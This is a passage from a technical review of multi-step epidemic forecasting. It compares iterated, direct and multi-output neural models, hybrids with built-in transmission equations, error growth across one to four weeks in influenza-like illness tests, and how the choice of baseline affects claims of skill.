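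A multi-output network uses shared weights to forecast all the weeks, so it learns from more errors per weight than a network that forecasts a single week. Ben Taieb and Atiya give a formula for this ratio. For a small network with two inputs, two hidden units and 100 observations, it gives about 11 training errors per weight if the network forecasts only week 4, and about 25 if it forecasts ten weeks together. The gain in information is smaller than the increase in this ratio, again because errors from the same origin overlap. Squared errors are also usually larger in later weeks, so those weeks dominate the training average, and the shared weights may fit a short lead such as week 1 less well than a network trained for that lead alone.

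### When each method should win

Iterated forecasts should be more accurate if the one-step model has the right form, because they make better use of limited data. If the form is wrong, direct models should do better once there is enough data, since each one is fitted to its own lead. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly US economic series. They fitted linear autoregressions, re-estimated them at every forecast origin, and divided the mean squared error of the direct forecast by that of the iterated one, so a ratio above 1 means the iterated forecast had the lower error.

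| Months used as input | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Iterated and direct forecasts have similar errors on average up to a year ahead. At 24 months, iteration was better on average with either window, and with 12 months of input the direct forecast's squared error was at least 29% higher in a tenth of the series. Many theorists had expected the opposite, reasoning that simple autoregressions are almost certainly misspecified. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* also finds, in theory and simulations, that iteration is more accurate in small samples and at long leads.

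Prices, wages and money were the exception. With four months of input, the direct forecasts for these series had 13% less squared error 12 months ahead than the iterated ones, but with 12 months of input the advantage disappeared. Marcellino and colleagues attribute the advantage to slowly fading effects of past shocks, which a short window can't capture. Reporting noise in epidemic counts has a similar effect, so a comparison that gives an iterated model a very short window may measure the effect of the window more than that of iteration.

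Ben Taieb and Atiya ran simulations that are more relevant to neural networks, which aren't linear. They drew 2,000 training series from each of three artificial processes, with lengths of 50, 100 and 400 observations (about one, two and eight years of weekly data), and forecast about ten steps ahead with small neural networks and the nearest-neighbour method. Ordinary iteration was erratic and usually had the highest variance, but it did well with neural networks when the true process was linear or was itself a small network. Direct models improved most as the series grew, and at 400 observations they generally had the least bias. Multi-output models had the lowest variance. Overall, Ben Taieb and Atiya preferred the compromise in which each network forecasts a block of neighbouring lead times.

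*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) shows that iterated forecasts don't always have more bias and less variance than direct ones, although results are usually summarized that way. Applying a nonlinear model twice can produce a richer formula than the model itself. In the paper's example, a formula with three terms becomes one with five, so the iterated version can sometimes fit a two-step relation that a direct model of the same size can't. The paper also shows that the variance of an iterated forecast is roughly the one-step variance times a factor that depends on the model's slopes. On electricity transformer data, the iterated version of a deliberately tiny network had lower error two steps ahead than the direct version, but its error varied more between training runs. Two steps are too few to test thoroughly how errors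 compound.

For linear models with two inputs, Green and colleagues prove that some one-step model can always match the best direct model two steps ahead, but one-step training may not find it. In the reporting-noise example, a coefficient of 0.85 would match the best direct forecast for week 4, but one-step training gives 0.72. This is consistent with Green and colleagues' simulations, where direct models tended to do better when measurement noise dominated, and iterated models when most of the variation came from real shocks to the process.

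A forecaster can also combine iterated and direct forecasting. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, start with an iterated forecast and train direct models to correct its errors at each lead. On simulated data and two forecasting competitions, the combined forecasts were at least about as accurate as the better of the two methods and sometimes beat both. *Stratify* (2024) generalises this approach by letting any method supply the first forecast or the correction.

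Epidemic forecasters usually have only a few seasons of data, and the reports are noisy. The short record is a disadvantage for separate direct models, and the noise is a disadvantage for iteration with a short window. A multi-output network is therefore a reasonable default for one to four weeks ahead. Multi-output forecasting also did best when Ben Taieb and colleagues compared five methods on 111 series from the NN5 forecasting competition, although they used a nearest-neighbour method rather than a network. None of those series is epidemic data, so the paired test of iterated and direct LSTMs on ILI, described in the next section, is more relevant.

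### Disease equations inside the network

Over long rollouts, a purely statistical network can drift to values that no epidemic could produce. Some researchers therefore build equations for transmission into the network. A common choice is the SIRS model, which divides the population into shares that are susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R):

$$\dot S=-\beta SI+\delta R,\qquad \dot I=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad \dot R=\gamma I-\delta R.$$

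A neural network can estimate the transmission rate β, recovery rate γ and rate of immunity loss δ, all of which can change over time. Infections grow at the rate βS − γ, where S is the susceptible share of the population, so growth slows as S falls. If the model forecasts too many infections in one week, S also falls sooner in the forecast, which limits how large the error can become. The forecast peak may still come at the wrong time.

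Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, found that adding transmission equations to a neural network is often not enough. On simulated epidemics, networks without these equations fitted the training period almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest. Adding a penalty for breaking the SIRS equations worked when the network had data on all three groups (susceptible, infected and recovered), but not when it had data only on infections, as in real surveillance. A network that estimated the rates of a SIRS model did well on simulated data but missed later waves in real data on influenza-like illness (ILI).

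The paper's own model, EpiNode, first splits the infection series into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. Three small networks turn these into values of β, γ and δ within set limits, and the SIRS equations then produce the forecast step by step. EpiNode had the lowest RMSE on all four simulated datasets and on ILI from one US region, 21% to 63% lower than the next-best model. On ILI its RMSE was 0.0093, compared with 0.0209 for the next-best model (another network based on differential equations), 0.0216 for the standard statistical model ARIMA and 0.0224 for an LSTM. EpiNode also placed the ILI peak in the right week on average, while several other models missed it by 28 weeks.

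EpiNode's ILI result is hard to interpret because of the models it was compared with. Su and colleagues tuned parts of EpiNode separately for each dataset but ran the competing models with default settings, and they included neither a last-value nor a seasonal baseline. The missing seasonal baseline matters more, because EpiNode itself forecasts beyond the origin by extending the trend in a straight line and repeating the last seasonal cycle. Much of its advantage on ILI could come from that repetition, and a seasonal baseline would have shown how much. The ILI score also comes from a single origin, with about 110 weeks of training data and 47 weeks to forecast, so it covers only one flu season. In addition, the SIRS equations assume that I is the share of people infected, while ILI is a share of outpatient visits, so the estimated rates may not describe real transmission.

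*EPI-SST* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the equations more directly. Its model calculates new infections as a weighted sum of recent ones, multiplied by a reproduction number that a transformer adjusts each week within limits. Replacing this rule with an unconstrained neural rollout raised the RMSE on COVID-19 hospital admissions, pooled over eight weeks, by 32%, from 0.332 to 0.437. Results also varied much more across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.184, compared with 0.035 for the full model. With so few runs and so much variation, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

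Error still rose with the horizon despite the equations. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to forecast 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks ahead, its pooled RMSE was 0.229, 0.288, 0.318 and 0.466. Accuracy also depended on how far the network could correct the equations. Halving the limits on two of these corrections roughly doubled the eight-week RMSE, to 0.662. EPI-SST had a lower RMSE than nine other models on all four datasets over weeks 2 to 8, but its lead was 14% on COVID-19 admissions, 7% on measles and only about 1% on COVID-19 deaths and mumps. Chen and colleagues did not include a last-value baseline either.

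## How fast does error grow in tests of recurrent and attention-based models?

In a large 2026 test by Jafari and colleagues on flu-like illness (ILI) in ten US regions, nearly all neural models had an RMSE two to three times as high four weeks ahead as one week ahead. Error has grown more slowly in some other tests, mostly on noisier series where even the one-week forecast has a large error.

### One to four weeks ahead in ten US regions

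Each region's series covers about 20 years of weekly ILI, up to early 2025. Jafari and colleagues trained the models on the earlier part and tested them on the later part. They used only the figures available on each forecast date, so the forecasts didn't benefit from later revisions. Most of the networks took the last 52 weeks as input. The RMSEs below are square roots of the reported mean squared errors (MSEs), which are averages over several training runs.

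| Model | Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 4 ÷ week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Iterated | 0.381 | 0.747 | 1.078 | 1.407 | 3.7 |
| TimeLLM | Multi-output | 0.628 | 0.785 | 0.914 | 1.025 | 1.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base size) | Multi-output | 0.428 | 0.731 | 0.948 | 1.142 | 2.7 |
| Chronos, original (base size) | Iterated, by simulation | 0.389 | 0.695 | 0.922 | 1.117 | 2.9 |
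| Temporal convolutional network (TCN) | Multi-output | 0.567 | 0.703 | 0.813 | 0.932 | 1.6 |
| Plain transformer | Multi-output | 0.449 | 0.669 | 0.802 | 0.948 | 2.1 |
| LSTM | Iterated | 0.348 | 0.598 | 0.778 | 0.910 | 2.6 |
| LSTM | Multi-output | 0.381 | 0.592 | 0.751 | 0.857 | 2.3 |
| PatchTST | Multi-output | 0.359 | 0.596 | 0.740 | 0.850 | 2.4 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on flu admissions | Multi-output | 0.352 | 0.575 | 0.718 | 0.823 | 2.3 |
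| MultiFoundationCore (mixture) | Multi-output | 0.344 | 0.553 | 0.689 | 0.792 | 2.3 |

Jafari and colleagues developed the most accurate model, MultiFoundationCore, which learns to combine the forecasts of several other networks. Its RMSE was 10% lower than ARIMA's one week ahead and 44% lower four weeks ahead. The ARIMA model was a first-order autoregression with no seasonal term, and it predicted each week from the previous week alone. The researchers also allowed its fitted coefficient to exceed 1, which can make an iterated forecast grow exponentially. The steep rise in ARIMA's error is therefore weak evidence about statistical models in general.

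TimeLLM and Chronos both borrow their design from language models, and both did worse than the best networks built for numbers. TimeLLM passes the series through GPT-2, a model trained on text. Its developers had reported strong results on ILI, but for forecasts 24 to 60 weeks ahead. The comparison with Chronos is less informative because Jafari and colleagues did not train it on ILI, and such training reduced TimeLLM's one-week MSE from 10.4 to 0.34.

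The test had no last-value baseline, so it can't show whether any of these models beat one. Jafari and colleagues instead report a normalized efficiency score, which compares a model with the mean of the observed values:

$$\mathrm{NNSE}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{MSE}/\mathrm{variance}}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1 and the historical mean scores 0.5. The mixture model scored 0.949 one week ahead and 0.792 four weeks ahead. But the mean is easy to beat at short leads. On the earlier autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, the last-value baseline would score 0.83 one week ahead, and the best possible model would score only 0.84.

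### What the growth ratio measures

For a random walk, the best possible forecast has a week-4 RMSE twice its week-1 RMSE. Most of the networks exceeded that ratio, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they forecast badly. ILI tends to keep rising or falling for several weeks, which raises the ratio even for the best possible forecast. Suppose 30% of each week's change carries over into the next week's change, and the rest is a new random shock. A shock in week 1 then also affects the changes in weeks 2 to 4, and the best possible forecast has a ratio of 2.6.

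The extra growth in the ILI test came almost entirely between weeks 1 and 2, when RMSE rose by 66% for PatchTST and 61% for the mixture model, compared with 41% for a random walk. From week 2 to week 4, RMSE rose by 43% for both models, almost the same as the random walk's 41%.

A low ratio can result from a poor forecast for the first week. TimeLLM and the TCN, which slides small filters along the input window, had the lowest ratios in the table. They also had the highest RMSE at week 1, and PatchTST was more accurate than either at every lead. Jafari and colleagues also trained models for week 1 alone, so the ratio can be recalculated with a better week-1 forecast.

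| Model | Week-1 RMSE, trained for weeks 1–4 | Week-1 RMSE, trained for week 1 only | Original ratio | Ratio with the one-week model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 0.567 | 0.397 | 1.64 | 2.35 |
| Plain transformer | 0.449 | 0.404 | 2.11 | 2.35 |
| iTransformer | 0.402 | 0.363 | 2.20 | 2.44 |
| PatchTST | 0.359 | 0.356 | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| MultiFoundationCore | 0.344 | 0.335 | 2.31 | 2.37 |

With the one-week models, the five ratios are nearly equal. The TCN's error had seemed to grow slowly because training it to forecast four weeks together had made its first-week forecasts much worse. TimeLLM is an exception, since its ratio rises only to 1.8.

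A smaller test on about three years of flu admissions gives a more extreme example. From week 1 to week 4, a standard LSTM's RMSE rose 2.7-fold, while a much smaller LSTM's rose about 11-fold. The smaller network was still more accurate at both leads, as the standard LSTM's RMSE was about four times as high at week 1 and 2% higher at week 4.

The two LSTMs in the main ILI test give the clearest comparison of iterated and direct forecasting, because they had the same input window, number of training steps and learning rate. The iterated LSTM's RMSE was 9% lower than the direct one's at week 1, about 1% higher at week 2 and 6% higher at week 4. This is consistent with errors compounding as the network reuses its own forecasts. The growth ratios, 2.6 for the iterated LSTM and 2.3 for the direct one, exaggerate this effect because the iterated LSTM started with a lower error. If it had started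 with the direct LSTM's week-1 error and still reached its own week-4 error, its ratio would have been 2.4.

### Pretraining and unseen regions

Jafari and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps most at weeks 3 and 4. This is true of PatchTST in absolute terms. Pretraining on flu admissions lowered its MSE by 0.005 at week 1 and by 0.044 at week 4. But in relative terms, its RMSE fell by 2% at week 1 and about 3% at each later week. The same pretraining lowered iTransformer's RMSE by 8% at week 1 and 5% at week 4.

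A separate test on the last six months of the series fits their conclusion better. In that test, pretraining PatchTST on admissions didn't help at week 1 but lowered RMSE by 8% at weeks 3 and 4. The test covers at most one flu season, though.

The choice of pretraining data also matters. Pretraining on M4, a collection of about 100,000 series from many fields, improved PatchTST's week-4 forecasts as much as pretraining on flu admissions did. Pretraining on weekly COVID-19 deaths helped PatchTST but raised iTransformer's week-4 RMSE by 3%. Retraining PatchTST on new ILI data every 10 weeks, instead of every 200, lowered its week-4 RMSE by 2.7%, almost as much as pretraining did.

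Jafari and colleagues also tested three networks on regions that they had left out of training.

| Model | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 4 ÷ week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.453 | 0.688 | 0.868 | 1.001 | 2.2 |
| Temporal fusion transformer (TFT) | 0.466 | 0.653 | 0.783 | 0.867 | 1.9 |
| PatchTST | 0.406 | 0.605 | 0.745 | 0.842 | 2.1 |

Compared with the main test, PatchTST's RMSE was 13% higher at week 1 but about the same at week 4. The TFT, which combines an LSTM with attention, showed a similar pattern, while the LSTM's error rose by about a sixth at both leads. The ratios fell mainly because week-1 error rose. This is also a fairly mild test of transfer to new places, because a network could train on data from the same flu season in a neighbouring region.

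### Slower growth on noisier series

State data are noisier than regional data, and error on them has grown somewhat more slowly. *The predictive skill of convolutional neural networks models for disease forecasting* (Lee, Ray and Safta, 2021) trained networks on ILI data from 49 US states and tested them on the 2018–19 season. A recurrent encoder-decoder's RMSE rose from 0.576 one week ahead to 1.052 four weeks ahead, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 2.1 for a TCN and 1.9 for a network that combines convolution with attention. The paper included a last-value baseline only for forecasts one week ahead, where the baseline's RMSE was 0.622 and the best network's was 0.554, 11% lower.

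Reporting noise lowers the growth ratio because it adds the same error variance at every lead. Suppose true ILI follows a random walk, and the noise in each report has three times the variance of one week's shock. Even a forecaster who knows the true current level then has an error variance of 1 + 3 at week 1 and 4 + 3 at week 4, in units of the shock variance. The ratio of the typical errors is √(7/4), or about 1.3, whereas without noise it would be 2. The ratio falls because noise increases the week 1 error by a larger proportion, even though the week 4 forecast is no better.

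This probably explains much of the slow error growth in a far more varied test. In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) divided surveillance records going back to 1910 into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases and tested 11 models one to four weeks ahead. They trained the nine neural models on 60% of the outbreaks and tested them on others. They fitted the two statistical models, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, separately to each outbreak, starting from as few as eight weeks of data. Exponential smoothing forecasts from past values and gives recent ones the most weight.

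| Model | Mean percentage error, week 1 | Mean percentage error, week 4 | Growth in percentage error | Growth in scaled WIS | Growth in RMSE (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 67% | 166% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Exponential smoothing | 56% | 100% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| TFT (attention-based) | 50% | 73% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 68% | 82% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Informer (attention-based) | 87% | 92% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
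| Multilayer perceptron | 65% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

How fast error grows depends heavily on the error measure. ARIMA's percentage error grew 2.5-fold, but its normalized RMSE grew only 1.3-fold. Percentage error and the scaled WIS both divide by the observed value, so weeks with very few cases can dominate them. For example, a forecast of 10 cases when 2 occur has a percentage error of 400%.

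Informer's error hardly grew because it was already high in week 1. The error of the multilayer perceptron, a simple network with neither recurrence nor attention, also stayed flat. Its percentage error was 15 points higher than the TFT's at week 1, but by week 4 the perceptron had the lowest error of all 11 models on all three measures, which is an advantage for someone who needs four weeks' notice.

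The best model also depended on the phase of the outbreak. Adiga and colleagues found that exponential smoothing did best before the peak and the TFT after it, while the perceptron and two related networks did consistently well in both phases. This is probably because exponential smoothing can extend the current trend, which works while an outbreak is growing, whereas the TFT has learned from thousands of other outbreaks how they decline. The design of the test may also help the networks. Every outbreak in the collection is a single wave of at most a year, plus a few weeks on either side, so a network can learn that a rise will soon end, which forecasters in early 2020 could not assume.

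### Error over a whole rollout

Many papers report only a pooled RMSE for leads 1 to H, which is not the RMSE at lead H:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_{1:H}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{RMSE}(h)^2}.$$

An RMSE pooled over leads 1 to H is lower than the RMSE at lead H because it includes the smaller errors of the early weeks. For a random walk whose weekly steps have standard deviation σ, the pooled RMSE is σ√((H+1)/2), while the RMSE at lead H is σ√H. The earlier figures for EPI-SST, the model with a built-in transmission rule, on COVID-19 hospital admissions are pooled errors.

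| Horizon H (weeks) | EPI-SST, pooled over 1 to H | Random walk, pooled over 1 to H (σ = 1) | Random walk, lead H only (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.229 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.288 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 0.318 | 2.12 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 2.35 | 3.16 |

EPI-SST's pooled error rose by 39% from H = 4 to H = 8, close to the random walk's 34%. If all four figures came from one model, they would imply an RMSE of 0.38 for weeks 5 and 6, 0.39 for weeks 7 and 8, and 0.83 for weeks 9 and 10.

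The error probably did not really double after week 8. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each horizon, with three runs per horizon. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.015 for the shorter horizons but 0.143 for H = 10, so at least one of the ten-week runs probably trained badly. The sweep mixes the difficulty of forecasting later weeks with the difficulty of training a model for a longer rollout. To separate them, a study would have to report RMSE at each lead from the same trained model.

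### When COVID-19 broke the seasonal pattern

All these ratios are averages over a test period, so they can be a poor guide when the disease changes suddenly. In late February and early March 2020, ILI rose at a time of year when it normally falls. Some patients had COVID-19, which has similar symptoms, and people changed how readily they went to a doctor. EpiDeep, a neural model that forecasts by comparing the current flu season with earlier ones, did not predict the rise.

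*Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic* (Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2020) adapted EpiDeep by combining it with a recurrent network that took in 15 other signals, including COVID-19 cases, test numbers and readings from home thermometers. During the three weeks of the unexpected rise in ILI, the combined model's one-week forecasts were more accurate than EpiDeep's in all ten regions and for the country as a whole. Over the next four weeks, as ILI fell, they were more accurate in only six of the 11 series. Recurrent networks given the COVID-19 signals but not what EpiDeep had learned from past seasons wrongly predicted flat or rising ILI during this decline.

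Over all seven weeks, the combined model was best in five of the 11 series, and a statistical model based on past flu seasons was best in another five. The new signals helped much more at the turn than over the whole period. Rodríguez and colleagues collected their data in May 2020, after the test weeks, so some signals may have been more complete than they were during those weeks.

The disruption lasted well beyond the first wave. *Forecasting Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Turner, Hulme-Lowe and Nagraj, 2022) tested a small neural network on US national and state ILI from February 2021 to May 2022, one to four weeks ahead. The network's design came from *Near-term forecasts of influenza-like illness* (2019), an evaluation on five earlier flu seasons. When trained only on data since January 2020, the network ranked in the top tenth of models for nearly a quarter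 of the forecasts but near the bottom for many others. Exponential smoothing trained on the same data was more consistent, ranking in the top half for about three-quarters of the state forecasts.

A built-in transmission rule did not make EPI-SST more accurate than EpiFNP, which has no such rule. Chen and colleagues tested four neural models on three-week-ahead forecasts through the 2019–20 season. EPI-SST had an RMSE of 1.46 percentage points of ILI and EpiFNP had 1.45, while the other two networks had 2.01 and 2.82. EPI-SST was better at estimating uncertainty, since its prediction intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should.

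### How much does the architecture explain?

Whether a network is recurrent or attention-based explains little of the error four weeks ahead. In the regional ILI test, the direct LSTM's RMSE at week 4 was 1% higher than that of PatchTST, an attention-based model, while the plain transformer's, also attention-based, was 12% higher. At week 1, the direct LSTM's error was 6% higher than PatchTST's, but the iterated LSTM's was 3% lower.

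The ranking also changes with the data. Chen and colleagues compared the same types of network with only 12 weeks of input, pooling errors over weeks 2 to 8. On COVID-19 admissions, the LSTM had an RMSE of 0.418 and PatchTST 0.425, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. On measles, where most counts are low, the LSTM's RMSE was 0.075 and PatchTST's was 0.127. PatchTST may need more than 12 weeks of input to perform at its best, but Chen and colleagues didn't test longer windows.

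Adding data changed error growth more than most architecture changes did. In the six-month ILI test, Jafari and colleagues trained the TFT on either 3 or 20 years of history. Using 20 years lowered the RMSE at week 4 by 15% but raised the error at week 1, and the growth ratio fell from 3.7 to 2.7. Adding hospital admissions to the three-year model's inputs lowered its week-4 RMSE by 12%.

The growth ratio also depends on the test period. PatchTST's ratio was 2.4 in the main test and 3.3 in the six-month test, a larger difference than the one between the iterated and direct LSTMs. Growth ratios from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same series, weeks and error measure.

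## Which baseline should a model have to beat, and how much does the choice matter?

Jafari, Su, Chen and their colleagues tested networks without a last-value baseline, and studies that include a baseline use different ones. Some baselines are much harder to beat than others, and the hardest one depends on the lead time and the disease.

### The candidates and what they assume

| Baseline | Forecast for lead h | Data it needs | Assumption |
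|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | The latest observation | One observation | The level stays where it is |
| Same weekday last week (daily data) | The latest observation for that weekday | One week | Reporting follows a weekly cycle, with no trend |
| Seasonal | The average for that calendar week in earlier years | At least one earlier year | This season has the usual timing and size |
| Historical mean | The average of all past observations | A record with both high and low periods | The series returns to its long-run average |
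| Extrapolated growth | The latest observation × (latest ÷ previous)<sup>h</sup> | Two observations | The growth rate stays the same |
| Exponential smoothing | An average of past values that gives recent ones the most weight | Enough history to fit one or a few weights | The level drifts slowly and the reports are noisy |
| ARIMA | A weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors | Enough history to fit several weights | The relation between past and future is linear and stable |

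For daily counts, it matters whether the baseline repeats the last value or the value from the same weekday a week earlier. Suppose laboratories report 120 cases on each working day and 60 on each weekend day. Repeating Sunday's figure for Monday gives an error of 60 although the epidemic hasn't changed, while repeating the previous Monday's figure gives no error. A network that beats the last-value baseline on daily data may therefore have learned only the weekly reporting pattern.

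Nobody can build a seasonal baseline for a new disease. For flu, a seasonal baseline ignores the current season, so its January forecast is the same after a mild December as after a severe one. The historical mean ignores the time of year as well. Papers often use it without calling it a baseline when they report R², which compares a model's squared error with that of the mean. A high R² at a short lead, like a high efficiency score in the regional ILI test, is weak evidence of skill.

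Simple exponential smoothing updates a running level, ℓ<sub>t</sub> = αy<sub>t</sub> + (1 − α)ℓ<sub>t−1</sub>, and forecasts that level for every future week. With α = 1, this is the same as the last-value baseline. A lower α averages out more reporting noise but makes the forecast respond more slowly to real changes. Other versions add a trend, and some shrink that trend a little each week.

ARIMA also includes the last-value baseline, which it reproduces when it models weekly changes and fits no weights. More complex forms have several weights and a seasonal term. Automatic versions try many combinations and keep the one with the best AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra weights. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) used an automatic ARIMA, refitted monthly, as a baseline for betting-market forecasts of cumulative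 case counts. The ARIMA in the regional ILI test by Jafari and colleagues was much simpler, so "beats ARIMA" means little unless a paper gives the ARIMA's form.

The hospital series used earlier shows how the simpler rules differ. Admissions were 100, 120, 150 and 180 in the first four weeks, then 300, 240 and 200.

| Baseline, from week 4 | Week 5 (observed 300) | Week 6 (observed 240) | Week 7 (observed 200) | MAE |
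|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 180 | 180 | 180 | 67 |
| Extrapolated growth (20% a week) | 216 | 259 | 311 | 71 |
| Exponential smoothing (α = 0.5) | 155 | 155 | 155 | 92 |
| Historical mean | 138 | 138 | 138 | 109 |

Extrapolated growth gives the best forecast for weeks 5 and 6 and the worst for week 7, after the peak has passed.

### The hubs' last-value forecast with intervals

Forecast hubs score whole distributions, so their baseline needs prediction intervals as well. In the US COVID-19 hub, the baseline's median is the latest weekly count, and its intervals come from past week-to-week changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* explains that the hub intended the baseline as a neutral reference point.

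*Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a 2026 study of West Nile virus, defines the rule as Y<sub>t+h</sub> = Y<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>h</sub>, where δ<sub>h</sub> comes from the distribution of past weekly changes. Each past change counts twice, once with its sign reversed, so the distribution is symmetrical. For example, past changes of 20, 30 and 30 become −30, −30, −20, 20, 30 and 30. This keeps the forecast's median at the last value even if the epidemic has only ever grown. The rule also cuts off values below zero.

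Other last-value baselines build their intervals differently. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, estimated the spread from the last five observations and used the same interval width at every lead. Across cases and deaths in the two countries, the baseline's 95% intervals contained 37 of 40 outcomes one week ahead but only 24 of 36 two weeks ahead.

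A baseline is easier to beat when its prediction intervals are too narrow. This effect is easiest to calculate with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates. The CRPS is the average distance between the outcome and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower scores are better, and the score for a single-number forecast equals its absolute error.

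Suppose the series is a random walk with normally distributed weekly shocks of standard deviation 1. Four weeks ahead, a last-value forecast with the correct standard deviation of 2 has an average CRPS of 1.13. If the forecast keeps the one-week standard deviation of 1, the average CRPS is 1.22, and with no intervals it is 1.60. A model that uses only the last value but has the correct intervals would therefore show a skill of 7.5% over the baseline with one-week intervals and 29% over the baseline with none.

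### Where the mean overtakes the last value

For any series that varies around a fixed average, the expected squared error of the last value is

$$E\left[(y_{t+h}-y_t)^2\right]=2V(1-\rho_h),$$

where V is the variance of the series and ρ<sub>h</sub> is the correlation between values h weeks apart. The squared error of the mean is simply V. The mean is therefore the better forecast once the correlation drops below 0.5. In the earlier autoregression, the correlation is 0.9<sup>h</sup>, or 0.53 at week 6 and 0.48 at week 7, so the mean overtakes the last value from week 7. With a coefficient of 0.8 it would do so from week 4.

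| Lead | Perfect model, RMSE | Last value, RMSE | Mean, RMSE | Perfect model's skill over last value | Perfect model's skill over mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.29 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 5% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 2.29 | 7% | 32% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 2.29 | 9% | 25% |
| 7 | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.29 | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.62 | 2.29 | 18% | 6% |
| 20 | 2.28 | 3.04 | 2.29 | 25% | 1% |

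The perfect model's error rises with lead time, but so does its skill relative to the last-value baseline, so a reader could mistake this growing advantage for good long-range forecasting. Relative to the mean, the same forecasts have lost almost all their skill by week 20.

The last value is hard to beat at week 1 and easy to beat at week 20, and the mean is the opposite, so neither is a demanding baseline at every lead. Against the better of the two at each lead, even a perfect model gains at most 13%, with the largest gain around weeks 6 and 7. No model could beat a correctly fitted ARIMA at any lead, because for this series it is the perfect model.

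For flu, the seasonal baseline is the natural replacement for the mean, and it can beat the last value at shorter lead times than the mean can. Suppose the autoregression describes departures from the normal level for the time of year. The last value then also misses any change in that normal level. If the level moves by more than about 1.3 (in units of the weekly shock) over four weeks, the seasonal baseline is better by week 4. This is most likely on the steep parts of a typical season. The comparison assumes that the forecaster knows the normal level, but a handful of past winters gives only a rough estimate.

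### The same forecasts against different baselines

In real flu forecasts, the choice of baseline can determine whether most models beat it. *Mind the Baseline*, a study from August 2025, compared ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and flu forecast hubs. The share of flu models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which baseline was used. A team could call its model skilful because it beat the weakest of the ten, even though it might lose to most of the others.

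*Baselines_Application_Data* (Stapper, 2025) provides the study's code and data. *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* (Stapper and Funk) documents a related software package that also contains ten baselines. Five correspond to rules in the table of candidates: the last value, the mean of all or recent values, a seasonal average of similar dates, exponential smoothing, and ARMA, which is ARIMA applied to the values themselves instead of their changes. Two others fit a trend, one by drawing a straight or curved line through the data and the other by checking whether the last few values are rising, falling or stable. The remaining three are a smoothed distribution of all past values, a split into trend, season and remainder, and a model for counts that makes the next expected count depend on recent ones. The package also offers several ways to build intervals around each forecast, including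 resampling past errors and simulating future paths.

*Mind the Baseline* set out criteria for a suitable baseline, and none of the ten baselines met all of them. Baselines with well-calibrated intervals, which contain the outcome about as often as they should, didn't necessarily forecast well. Wide intervals can be reliable but vague, so a tester may have to compromise between good calibration and a baseline that is hard to beat. The study recommends choosing the baseline deliberately and suggests ways to make comparisons fairer when no ideal baseline exists.

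The choice of baseline also changed the ranking of the models. This can happen when a tester calculates a ratio for each place and then averages the ratios, though not when the tester divides every model's total error by the same number. Suppose two models forecast one state where admissions are rising and one where they are flat.

| | Error, rising state | Error, flat state | Mean ratio to last value | Mean ratio to extrapolated growth |
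|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 80 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Last value | 200 | 10 | | |
| Extrapolated growth | 50 | 40 | | |

Model B ranks first when the baseline is the last observed value, but Model A ranks first when the baseline is extrapolated growth. The ranking changes because each baseline gives the most weight to errors in the state where its own error was smallest. Using the geometric mean of the ratios avoids this reversal, as long as every model has forecast the same places and weeks.

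Bracher and colleagues collected forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland over ten weeks in late 2020. Their preregistered plan named only the last-value baseline. They later added two more because they saw a need for comparisons that were simple but "not completely naive". One extends the growth between the last two weeks, and the other uses exponential smoothing. The table gives the mean WIS of all three baselines and of the median ensemble of the submitted models.

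| Target | Lead (weeks) | Last value | Extrapolated growth | Exponential smoothing | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 1 | 12,998 | 10,522 | 11,014 | 8,094 |
| Cases, Germany | 2 | 25,543 | 26,195 | 28,625 | 25,017 |
| Deaths, Germany | 1 | 263 | 134 | 190 | 135 |
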